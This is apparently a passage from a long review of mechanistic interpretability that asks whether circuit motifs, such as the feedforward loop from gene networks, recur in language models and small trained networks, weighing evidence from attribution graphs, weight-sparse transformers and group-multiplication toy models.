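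MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B they make up about 4% of all nodes but up to 41% of the nodes in a circuit. If a circuit contains a tenth of all nodes and 41% of those are MLP blocks, it includes practically every MLP block in the model. Two such circuits would have a similarity of 0.25 on Li and Subramani's scale of 0 to 1 even if they shared no attention heads. Of the 17 components that all six of the model's circuits share, 14 are MLP blocks. The remaining three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, while the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task.

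There were exceptions. Disabling the components that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so these components were specific to addition. Disabling the neuron circuit for names left accuracy on names unchanged. This is unsurprising because the known circuit for names consists of attention heads, and the neuron circuit contains only MLP neurons.

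In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, which researchers often prefer to neurons, were about as specific as circuits made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

These results are little evidence about motifs, because Li and Subramani compared which nodes appear, not how they connect. If a model added numbers with different neurons on different prompts but always arranged them in the same way, consistency would be close to zero even though the arrangement would be a motif. Testing for this would require a rule that recognizes the same arrangement in different neurons.

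### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Training a model with very few connections is one way to make wiring easier to compare. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do each task. They removed a node by fixing its activity at its average value. At the same level of accuracy, the circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model badly damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

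The group worked out three circuits by hand. One determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value, so at the end of the text it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

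Another circuit tracks the type of a variable. A program may begin with `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and the model must later predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. An early head copies the name `current` onto the token that gives the type. When the name appears again, a later head matches it to this copy and retrieves the type.

The remaining circuit counts brackets to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head responds only if the average is high enough. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model can tell them apart. After 20 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.1, so we would expect the model to close it with one bracket too few.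 Gao and colleagues found that the model did fail on long lists. They could also make it add a second bracket to a simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may count by averaging too.

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that universal circuit motifs appear in both sparse and dense models, but they did not test this. Their circuits can be compared with the induction head, though:

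| Circuit | What marks the position to read | What the later head copies |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | A previous-token head adds the preceding token | The token at that position |
| Variable type | An early head adds the variable's name | The variable's type |
| Closing a quotation | A neuron detects an opening mark | The type of mark |

In both the induction and variable-type circuits, one head writes a label at a position, and a later head uses that label to find the position and copy other information from it. This is more specific than matching and copying, which every attention head does when it reads from positions with matching keys and copies their values. The two circuits perform different tasks, with different components and in different models, so their shared pattern is better evidence of a circuit motif than more induction heads would be.

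The labelling arrangement still appears in only two examples. The group chose the three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The bracket circuit also combines two heads, but its first head writes an average instead of a label. This evidence doesn't show how common the labelling arrangement is among the other 17 tasks, let alone in a whole model.

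Gao and colleagues took a first step toward comparing sparse and dense models. They trained one of each together and learned translations between their activity. When they changed the sparse model's activity representing the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change for predicting a colon worked less well. Since the sparse model had learned to imitate the dense one, the agreement is not independent evidence of universality.

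Sparse wiring might make it possible to count motifs, because each connection is a distinct arrow, as in a transcription network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a large fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of the dense models it tested. But the nodes in a circuit also do other things. The four components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses nine, and the main components of the bracket circuit have 283. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, so motif counts from a small sparse model might not apply to the models people use.

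### The layered shape of attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs cover a model that people use, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate features that promote the word "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step and does not only recall that Dallas goes with Austin.

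In most of their graphs, paths start at input features, which represent tokens or other simple properties of the text, pass through more abstract features, and end at output features, which are best described by the words they promote. The last position in the text usually has active features in every layer, while earlier positions have them mainly in the early layers. The model therefore seems to fetch information from earlier tokens first, then do much of the remaining computation at the last position.

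Part of this shape follows from the method. A graph has to start with the tokens and end with the predicted word, and the researchers remove the less important nodes before they look at it. But the method doesn't require the middle features to be more abstract, so that part is a finding about the model. The layered shape is too large and too loose to be a motif as the labelling arrangement might be. It describes the layout of a whole computation, much as high equivariance describes a whole layer. Lindsey and colleagues also list smaller recurring structures, including default circuits and paths that converge on the same target.

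The graphs also leave out the matching of queries to keys, which is the step that defines an induction head. The method takes the model's attention weights as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why the head read from the first position. A search for recurring patterns in these graphs would miss any motif that consists of this matching.

Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even for simple prompts, and they think only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. To make their diagrams readable, they remove nodes and group features by hand, and many of the remaining features have routine roles, such as marking that a prompt is about numbers. Two simplified diagrams may therefore look alike partly because people simplified them in the same way.

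*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by using a program to group the nodes and describe the groups. Arora and colleagues note that researchers had already found very similar two-step circuits for the question about Dallas in Claude Haiku, another closed model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is evidence of universality for one kind of question, found by people who knew what to expect. The automatic descriptions predicted which input tokens drove each group about as well as human descriptions did (correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and they predicted the groups' effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). Arora and colleagues demonstrated this on a circuit that people had already studied, where agreement is easier to get than on a new one.

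Other patterns carry over less well. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a line that has to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, and changing them changes the line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for similar planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom planned the line around the rhyme, though they often identified it early.

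A simpler form of planning did recur. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" reliably. But the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had features for the coming word, and making these features five times as active when the model was wrong made "an" much more likely. The same mechanism can be present in several models of one family but determine the answer only in the largest. A search for universal circuits limited to correct answers would miss it in the smaller models.

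## Does the feedforward loop of gene networks recur in artificial networks?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, its Texas features raise the score of "Austin" both directly and by activating "say Austin" features, which also raise it. Features for naming a capital do the same. Lindsey and colleagues observed that one group of features often influences another through several paths of different lengths, and noted that this is a coherent feedforward loop in Alon's taxonomy. In the biologists' notation, Texas is X, "say Austin" is Y and the word "Austin" is Z, and all three arrows are positive.

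The companion paper on the method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), gives more examples from a smaller model with 18 layers. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", features for each word promote the answer through features for saying the word's initial, and they also have a direct edge to it. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, the features for Jordan reach "basketball" both directly and through features for discussions of basketball.

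The wiring is therefore present in at least two models. It is a network motif only if it occurs more often than in comparable randomized networks, which is hard to test because of the way these models pass information.

### The direct route

Each feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and features in later layers read the stream by taking its dot product with vectors of their own. These vectors are rarely exactly orthogonal, so almost any feature has some effect on almost any later one. Ameisen and colleagues call the unwanted part of this effect interference, because it gives large weights even to pairs of features that are never active together. If A activates B and B activates C, the vector A added is usually still in the stream when C reads it, so nearly every indirect path from A to C comes with a direct one.

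In *E. coli*, most pairs of operons have no edge between them, so a direct edge is informative. In an attribution graph, almost every possible edge has some strength, and the researcher decides which to keep. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) drops all edges weaker than a cutoff. Suppose the edges from A to B, B to C and A to C have strengths of 5, 4 and 1. A cutoff of 2 leaves a chain, while a cutoff of 0.5 leaves a feedforward loop.

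By contrast, feedforward loops are impossible in a network without a residual stream if each layer connects only to the next, however the network is trained. A, B and C would have to lie in three successive layers, so the arrow from A to C would skip a layer.

### Published counts of other patterns

The first counts used layered networks like these. In 2020 Matteo Zambra, Amos Maritan and Alberto Testolin looked for motifs in small multilayer networks and found that the choice of initial weights strongly affected which motifs emerged.

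Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, trained 350 networks with four hidden layers, each starting from different random weights, to compute the forces a simulated hawkmoth needs to hover. They repeatedly removed weights and retrained until 98% of the weights were gone. They then compared each network with 1,000 random ones that had the same number of nodes and connections in each layer. Chains were much rarer than in the random networks, while bi-fans, bi-parallel patterns, and patterns with several connections entering or leaving one node were much more common. Average Z-scores were above 10 or below −10, and the 350 networks had similar profiles.

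Much of this result reflects how unevenly connections are spread across neurons. The random networks kept the number of connections in each layer but not the number for each neuron, so any training that concentrates connections on a few neurons produces an excess of converging patterns. If Zahn and colleagues had kept each neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, as Alon's group did, the counts of converging, diverging and three-node chain patterns would have been the same in the random networks as in the trained ones, because in a layered network those numbers determine the counts. Only patterns such as the bi-fan and bi-parallel would still have tested how the connections are arranged. The similarity between the 350 networks shows that training and pruning lead to similar connectivity from different starting points. But all of them learned the same task, so it does not show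 that the profile is specific to that task.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution graphs for questions that a language model answered from retrieved documents, with 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers for each of three datasets. Graphs for correct answers had a smaller share of trios of nodes with no edges among them and a larger share of trios in which two nodes point to a third. They also had more edges for their size, which by itself reduces the share of empty trios. When 10% of pairs are connected at random, 73% of trios are empty, compared with 51% when 20% are connected. Without a null model, the difference in trios may only reflect the difference in density. The paper did not report feedforward loops separately.

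Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, applied measures from brain research to networks that link features active together in two small Gemma 3 models. These links have no direction, so the networks cannot show whether feature A acts on feature C directly, through feature B, or both.

### A census of 99 attribution graphs

One post from February 2026 did count feedforward loops and compare the counts with those in randomized networks. LessWrong's moderation rejected the post automatically under a rule against text written with heavy use of a language model. No editor or referee has checked its numbers, though the rejection does not show that they are wrong.

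The post covers 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public collection, with between 24 and 433 nodes each. Its program counted all the three-node patterns in each graph and compared the counts with those in 1,000 randomized versions. The feedforward loop was enriched in every graph, with a mean Z-score of +25.7 and a maximum of +63.5. Chains of two arrows were enriched in 97% of graphs, with a mean Z-score of +19.8. Patterns with mutual arrows were mostly depleted, and so was the three-node circle, which never occurred.

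According to the post, the randomized networks kept each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows and allowed arrows to run only from earlier to later layers. The reported depletion of circles and mutual pairs is incompatible with that description. If every arrow runs forwards, no randomized network can contain a circle or a mutual pair. The real graphs contain none either, so the difference between the counts and the standard deviation are both zero, which leaves the Z-score undefined. Depletion means a negative Z-score, which requires randomized networks that contain circles and mutual pairs, so some of their arrows must have run backwards.

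The Z-score for chains also conflicts with the post's description of its null model. If every node keeps its numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows and there are no circles or mutual pairs, one more loop means one fewer chain, as in the profiles of the microbial networks, so the two Z-scores must be equal and opposite. A mean of +25.7 for loops would require −25.7 for chains, but the post reports +19.8. Either the description is wrong or the program didn't follow it.

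Comparison with randomized networks that allow backward arrows exaggerates the excess of feedforward loops. As in the test on the worm, only six of the eight ways to point the arrows among three connected nodes make a feedforward loop when arrows can run in either direction. If every arrow must follow a fixed order of the nodes, the only possible arrangement is a feedforward loop. Any graph of a single pass through a language model will therefore have more feedforward loops than randomized networks that ignore direction.

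One of the post's graphs shows how large this effect can be. It has 69 nodes and 876 edges, and the post reports a Z-score of +19.0 for its loops. About 37% of the 2,346 possible forward edges are present. If these were placed at random among the forward pairs, about 0.37³ of the 52,394 trios of nodes would form loops, which is about 2,700. If the same number of edges could point either way, there would be about 1,100 loops, with a standard deviation of about 75. A graph with no special tendency to form loops would then have a Z-score of about 20, simply because its edges run forwards.

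Keeping each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows fixed would narrow this gap, because early nodes mostly send arrows and late nodes mostly receive them. On the same assumption of evenly scattered arrows, the expected number of loops rises to roughly 1,900, still well below 2,700. These are rough estimates from the post's figures, and real graphs are not evenly connected. On these estimates, a score of +25.7 is not evidence that language models favour the loop.

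The post compared Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B on one prompt. Their significance profiles were similar, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 where 1 means identical. But all three models have a residual stream and run forwards, so the same bias would make their profiles alike. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for modular arithmetic in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families and found that 52% to 82% of their structure was similar. It concluded that calling any pattern universal would need much broader evidence.

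### A null model without cycles

*Random acyclic networks* (2009) provides a suitable null model. It puts the nodes in order, keeps each node's actual numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, and otherwise connects the nodes at random, allowing only connections that respect the order. Karrer and Newman's *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (2009) lists feed-forward neural networks among the networks such models describe, and its models agreed surprisingly well with measurements from real acyclic networks. If the same held for attribution graphs, most of their apparent structure would follow from the order of the nodes and their numbers of connections.

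In an attribution graph, a feature can act only on features in later layers, and only at the same position in the text or a later one. Suppose one arrow runs from layer 1 to layer 2 and another from layer 5 to layer 6. Swapping their targets would create an arrow from layer 5 back to layer 2, so the program must reject the swap. It must also reject any swap that would create an arrow to an earlier position.

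*Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (2010) warns that randomizing a network in this way can break it into separate pieces, which interrupts the causal flow. The problem should be milder for pruned attribution graphs, because every node except the outputs has at least one outgoing arrow, and randomization preserves this. Following the arrows forward from any node therefore always leads to an output.

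Even this null model would not account for every ordinary cause of loops. Features at the same position can influence each other through the residual stream, while features at different positions can do so only through an attention head. Trios at one position are therefore more likely to be fully connected, as are trios of neighbouring neurons in Artzy-Randrup and colleagues' model of the worm. A fair test would also have to preserve the number of arrows within and between positions.

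### One loop or many?

The count also depends on what researchers treat as a node. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and all have positive edges to the same later features. If three Texas features and four "say Austin" features all act on the word "Austin", one loop in the simplified diagram becomes 12 in the full graph. Alon requires four occurrences that share no nodes, and since all 12 loops end at the same node, they would count as only one.

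Grouping similar features beforehand removes the duplicates. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B. Based on how features responded to short test prompts, they sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, including Texas, Austin and "say Austin". To check the groups, they suppressed those for each of the 49 other states in turn and strengthened those for Texas, which made the model answer "Austin" for 40 of the states. The same intervention worked for 38 states with groups made by people and for none with randomly chosen features.

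The result supports the groups as meaningful units, though the method worked less well in a similar test on painters, where it redirected only 18.9% of answers. Grouping also leaves too few trios of nodes to count. Eight nodes form only 56, so a statistical test would have to combine many graphs whose groups were made by the same rule.

The number of feedforward loops also depends on the tool that extracts the features. Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder, the second model that supplies the features, lets one feature write to all later layers. A per-layer transcoder has a separate set of features for each layer. When the 18-layer model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version showed a path of length seven made of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. If seven features each act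 on all the later ones, they contain 35 feedforward loops. Merging them into one feature removes all 35 without any change to the language model.

The edges also don't always match the model's own computation. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature's activity, the effects one layer later were fairly similar in their approximation and in the real model, but the differences grew over further layers. Evidence for long indirect routes is therefore weaker than evidence for direct ones.

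### What could the loop do without time?

*Topological Generalizations of network motifs* calls the coherent feedforward loop of gene networks a "persistence detector" because it ignores brief signals. This function depends on Y, the loop's intermediate regulator, building up gradually, as do the pulses and faster responses that *Using graph concepts to understand the organization of complex systems* attributes to feedforward loops.

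A language model has no counterpart to this delay within one pass. It computes each feature once per position, and the value neither accumulates nor decays. The direct output of the Texas features stays in the residual stream until the "say Austin" features have added theirs. The last step then reads both together, so the signal never arrives by one route before the other.

Time does pass between words, because the model runs again for each one. The closest known equivalent of a persistence detector may be the bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found, which responds only when the average of a signal over the preceding text is high enough. The circuit uses two attention heads in sequence, and their description of it includes no feedforward loop.

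The feedforward loop's logic is a better candidate for recurrence than its timing. A feature is active only if the sum of its incoming edges exceeds a threshold. Suppose the direct and indirect routes each contribute 0.6. A threshold of 1 then requires both routes (AND), while a threshold of 0.5 requires only one (OR). The same wiring can therefore implement either kind of logic, as in gene networks.

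The target in the Texas example is the score of a word, which has no threshold. Suppose the direct route adds 2 to the score of "Austin" and the indirect route adds 3. If the best rival word has a score of 4, "Austin" wins only with both contributions. If the rival has a score of 1, either contribution is enough. Whether the sum behaves like AND or OR therefore depends on the rival's score, which changes from prompt to prompt.

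Even true AND logic would add little if Y depended only on X, because Y would be active only when X was, and "X and Y" would be the same condition as Y alone. The gene loop benefits from the combination because Y lags behind X. In Claude, the indirect route adds something because "say Austin" also receives input from the features for naming a capital. The indirect route therefore responds to Texas and capital together, while the direct route responds to Texas whatever the question is.

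Even in a network without time dynamics, feedforward loops whose routes oppose each other can do more than loops whose routes agree. Ameisen and colleagues point out that no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from features for the separate numbers. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a wrong sum. The model therefore needs intermediate features that respond to particular pairs of numbers.

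The same limit applies to XOR. An incoherent feedforward loop gets around it with a single intermediate feature. Let x and y be 0 or 1, and let

B = ReLU(x + y − 1)

C = x + y − 2B

B is active only when both inputs are on. C is 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, because each input raises C directly and lowers it through B. Without the direct routes, the network would need a second intermediate feature to pass on the sum of the inputs. The wiring can compute this function, but none of the language-model circuits described here is known to work this way. The gene version has a related function that does not depend on timing, since the galactose loop can respond most strongly to a signal of intermediate strength.

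Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests another use for the direct route. To answer 36 + 59, the model has features for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. These directly promote answers ending in 5, and they also feed features for sums ending in 95. A separate path estimates the rough size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for 95, the answers spread over a band of numbers, perhaps because the size estimate still worked. Several routes to the output may therefore let a model give an approximate answer when the more precise combination fails. But the experiment did not also remove the direct route, so it does not establish how much that route contributes.

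Ameisen and colleagues already have a technique that can separate the direct and indirect routes. Their interventions hold later features fixed within a chosen range of layers. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act on "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so extending the range past layer 13 blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct effect. They used this to find which layers matter, but comparing the effects before and after extending the range could also measure how much each side of a loop contributes.

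Attention implements AND more naturally than adding contributions does. A head multiplies the weight it gives a position by the value stored there, so a useful result requires both a match and something to copy. Ordinary attribution graphs leave out the matching step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the weights through pairs of interacting features and adds this explanation to the graphs. A search for loops with AND logic would need such graphs, in which two features can act together on a connection as well as on a node.

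## Are motifs a middle level between case studies and universal laws?

The feedforward loop recurs in language models, but its best-studied function in cells depends on timing and does not carry over to these models. A researcher who knows only that a pattern recurs can therefore infer little about the next network that contains it, so recurrence alone does not make motifs a middle level between case studies and universal laws.

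### What a middle-level generalization has to do

The sociologist Robert Merton argued for a middle level of theory in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949). He thought sociology had plenty of small working hypotheses and too many attempts at a theory of all society. He recommended "theories of the middle range", which use a few assumptions to explain a limited class of cases. One of his examples drew on surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Military policemen were rarely promoted, yet they were happier with their chances of promotion than men in the Air Corps, where it was common. Merton and Alice Kitt explained such findings by proposing that people judge their position against a reference group, which for an unpromoted airman included many promoted men.

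This theory does four things that a motif would also have to do. It covers more than one case, because people other than soldiers also make comparisons. It applies only when people compare themselves with an identifiable group. It predicts the attitudes of people nobody has surveyed yet. And it spares a researcher who knows the reference group from having to explain each institution from scratch.

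Generalizations in biology usually have exceptions, and the philosopher John Beatty argued in 1995 that biology has no laws of its own. He held that a general statement about living things either follows from mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes something that evolution happened to produce and could undo. For example, Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two copies of a gene goes into half of its eggs or sperm evolved, and some genes have evolved ways to break it. Sandra Mitchell answered that Beatty's standard for a law was too high. In her view, generalizations depend on conditions that are more or less stable, and a rule with exceptions is still useful to someone who knows how far to trust it.

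In 2013 Arnon Levy and William Bechtel used Alon's network motifs to show how such a rule can explain a mechanism. People usually explain a mechanism by describing its parts, but Levy and Bechtel argued that leaving out the parts can improve the explanation when the mechanism's behaviour depends mostly on how they are connected. An AND loop, for example, delays its response whatever its proteins are for. Sara Green argued in 2015 that design principles are general because they describe constraints on which arrangements can perform a function, whatever the system is made of. Lim and Tang's search found such a constraint, since only two core designs of three enzymes adapted robustly. Green, Levy and Bechtel also argued that a design principle can hold even if natural selection did not produce the design for that function. If they are right, network motifs could be useful generalizations whether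 or not selection favoured them.

Neuroscientists can now switch chosen neurons on and off in a behaving animal, but such an experiment can yield a huge number of measurements and no clear hypothesis. In 2018, Oliver Braganza and Heinz Beck proposed circuit motifs as a source of hypotheses that can be tested at several levels. For example, a researcher might claim that a group of inhibitory neurons provides feedback inhibition, in which excitatory cells activate inhibitory cells that suppress them in return. This claim has implications for the wiring, the activity of the cells and behaviour, and evidence at any of these levels could refute it.

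### Arguments for and against

The best argument for motifs in neural networks is that they save researchers work. For example, one template describes most of the wiring of InceptionV1's whole family of curve detectors. Motifs would also be useful if universality is only partly true, because they could be the part that transfers between models. In 2020, Olah and colleagues left open the possibility of such "in between worlds", where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others afresh for each model. They imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that applied across models if universality held in its strongest form. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

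One argument against motifs is that researchers may define them too loosely for any evidence to count against them. For example, almost any unit with two positive inputs can pass as unioning over cases. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But calling the circuit an instance of a motif adds no further prediction unless the motif has conditions of its own.

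Patterns may also follow from the architecture and not from training, as many of the feedforward loops in language models probably do.

Finally, a motif may be worth studying in its own right even if it follows from a deeper theory. Astronomers still use Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's theory made them more useful, because it explains when they fail, for instance when the planets' pull on one another becomes significant.

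Three kinds of experiments on small networks are relevant to these arguments. In each, the researchers knew the task completely and could train many networks on it.

### Networks that combine permutations

There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, called permutations. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. A group is a set of operations that combine in this way, where one operation changes nothing and each has an inverse that undoes it. Addition on a clock face also forms a group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two elements of a group and output their product.

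A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the product of their elements. It is irreducible if it does not break down into smaller representations. The group of permutations of five objects has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One assigns the number 1 to every permutation, so it does not distinguish between them. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices.

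Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks store the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs, multiply them, and give each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is correct, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects that c and the correct answer put in the same place, minus one. A network that uses both the sign and the standard representation, with equal weight, would produce scores like these:

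| Candidate answer | Objects in the right place | Standard | Sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| Two objects swapped | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Three objects rotated | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| All five rotated | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With the standard representation alone, the correct answer scores 2 higher than the next-best answer. Adding the sign representation raises this margin to 3, so a network gains by using more than one representation.

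Chughtai and colleagues analysed one network by hand and then automated the analysis of 56, covering seven groups, two architectures and four random starting points for each combination. They reported that all 56 fitted the algorithm. The general template clearly saved work, but it did not determine which representations a network would use. In 50 training runs on the permutations of five objects, which differed only in their random starting point, networks most often learned the sign and standard representations. Some learned other representations or a larger number of them, and none learned the representation of size 6. Chughtai and colleagues called this weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Strong universality would require the same features and circuits in every network.

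Within a year, other researchers disputed the template itself. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same architecture on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, the neurons responded to cosets, which in the simplest case are sets of permutations that move a given object to a given place.

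One of their examples shows how such a neuron works. Combining two permutations moves object 1 to place 5 only if the permutation applied first moves object 1 to some place k and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 5. The first permutation adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on where it puts object 1. The second adds the negative of the number for the place whose object it moves to place 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. If they don't cancel, the product does not move object 1 to place 5, and the neuron, when active, lowers the score of every answer that does. It thus eliminates answers, as the negative witnesses do in networks that evaluate logical formulas.

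ReLU discards half of this information. The five possible numbers from each side make 25 combinations. Five sum to zero, ten give a positive total and activate the neuron, and ten give a negative total, which ReLU turns into zero, so other neurons have to cover those ten. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which treats positive and negative totals alike. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which their account predicts and the matrix account does not.

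Both accounts predict much the same scores, because counting the cosets that a candidate shares with the correct answer amounts to counting the objects in the right place, which is the trace plus one. The outputs alone therefore could not distinguish the two accounts, so identifying a motif only from what a circuit does can lead to mistakes.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both earlier groups had missed. For the standard representation, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors, which a permutation reorders. Each neuron corresponds to one pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Neurons built this way necessarily respond to cosets and stay within one irreducible representation, which explains both earlier observations.

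The account also explains why networks seldom learned another representation of size 4, the standard one multiplied by the sign, which had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues showed that the smallest suitable set for this representation has ten vectors and so needs 100 neurons, while the main network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed had only 128. Ordering the representations by the size of their smallest set, but not by matrix size, reproduces how often networks learned them. The explanation came after the data, but it is specific enough to test on other groups.

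To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. On 100 networks trained on the permutations of five objects, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took about a third as long as trying every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, many of which do not fit the account, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. A program based on the coset account alone guaranteed nothing for any network, although this could partly reflect how they wrote it. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm and got similar results, so a successful intervention is weaker support for the coset account than it seems.

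The sign representation provides the best evidence for a motif in this work. Let s and t be the signs of the two permutations. All of Stander and colleagues' networks had at least two neurons for the sign, and Wu and colleagues describe the circuit as resting on two:

ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s)

The sum is 0 if the signs agree and 2 if they differ, so it encodes whether the product is even or odd. InceptionV1's dog-head circuit has the same expression under full inhibition, with evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head in place of s and t. The wiring recurs in a different kind of network with entirely different inputs, and the researchers who described it were not looking for a shared pattern. The dog-head weights may fall well short of full inhibition, which would make the match looser.

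The motif also follows from simple arithmetic. A layer of ReLU units needs two units with opposite weights to compute an absolute value. The condition for the motif is therefore that a ReLU network has to detect a mismatch between two signals. If the network used squaring units instead, one neuron would be enough, because (s − t)² is already 0 or 4 for the two signals s and t. The motif should then be unnecessary, which researchers could test by training networks of both kinds.

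Theory has since explained more of the family. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) showed that weights built from representations give the largest margin between right and wrong answers under a limit on the size of the weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed training itself and proved that, from almost any random starting point, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror-image partner, if it has one). In groups where the order of operations doesn't matter, such as addition on a clock face, each neuron ends up with the representation that was strongest in it at the start, and every possible representation is equally likely. In principle, researchers could therefore predict a neuron's representation from its random starting weights,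 as Chughtai and colleagues had hoped.

The proof covers two-layer networks with squaring units that see every possible pair of inputs during training. It does not cover the ReLU networks in the experiments or explain how they generalize to unseen pairs. *Math for AI safety (2026)*, a September invitation to mathematicians, still describes the choice of representations as something researchers discover after training. Much as Beatty would, it also distinguishes the theorem that the algorithm gives the right answer from the empirical finding that trained networks use it.

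### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a harder test, because the template itself seemed to vary. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The networks usually place the numbers around a circle, but they can combine them in at least two ways.

On an ordinary clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Each hour spans 30°, so 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. This requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two points. The pizza algorithm averages the points instead. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. For some pairs, the midpoint's direction differs from half the sum by 180°, but doubling makes that difference a full turn, which has no effect.

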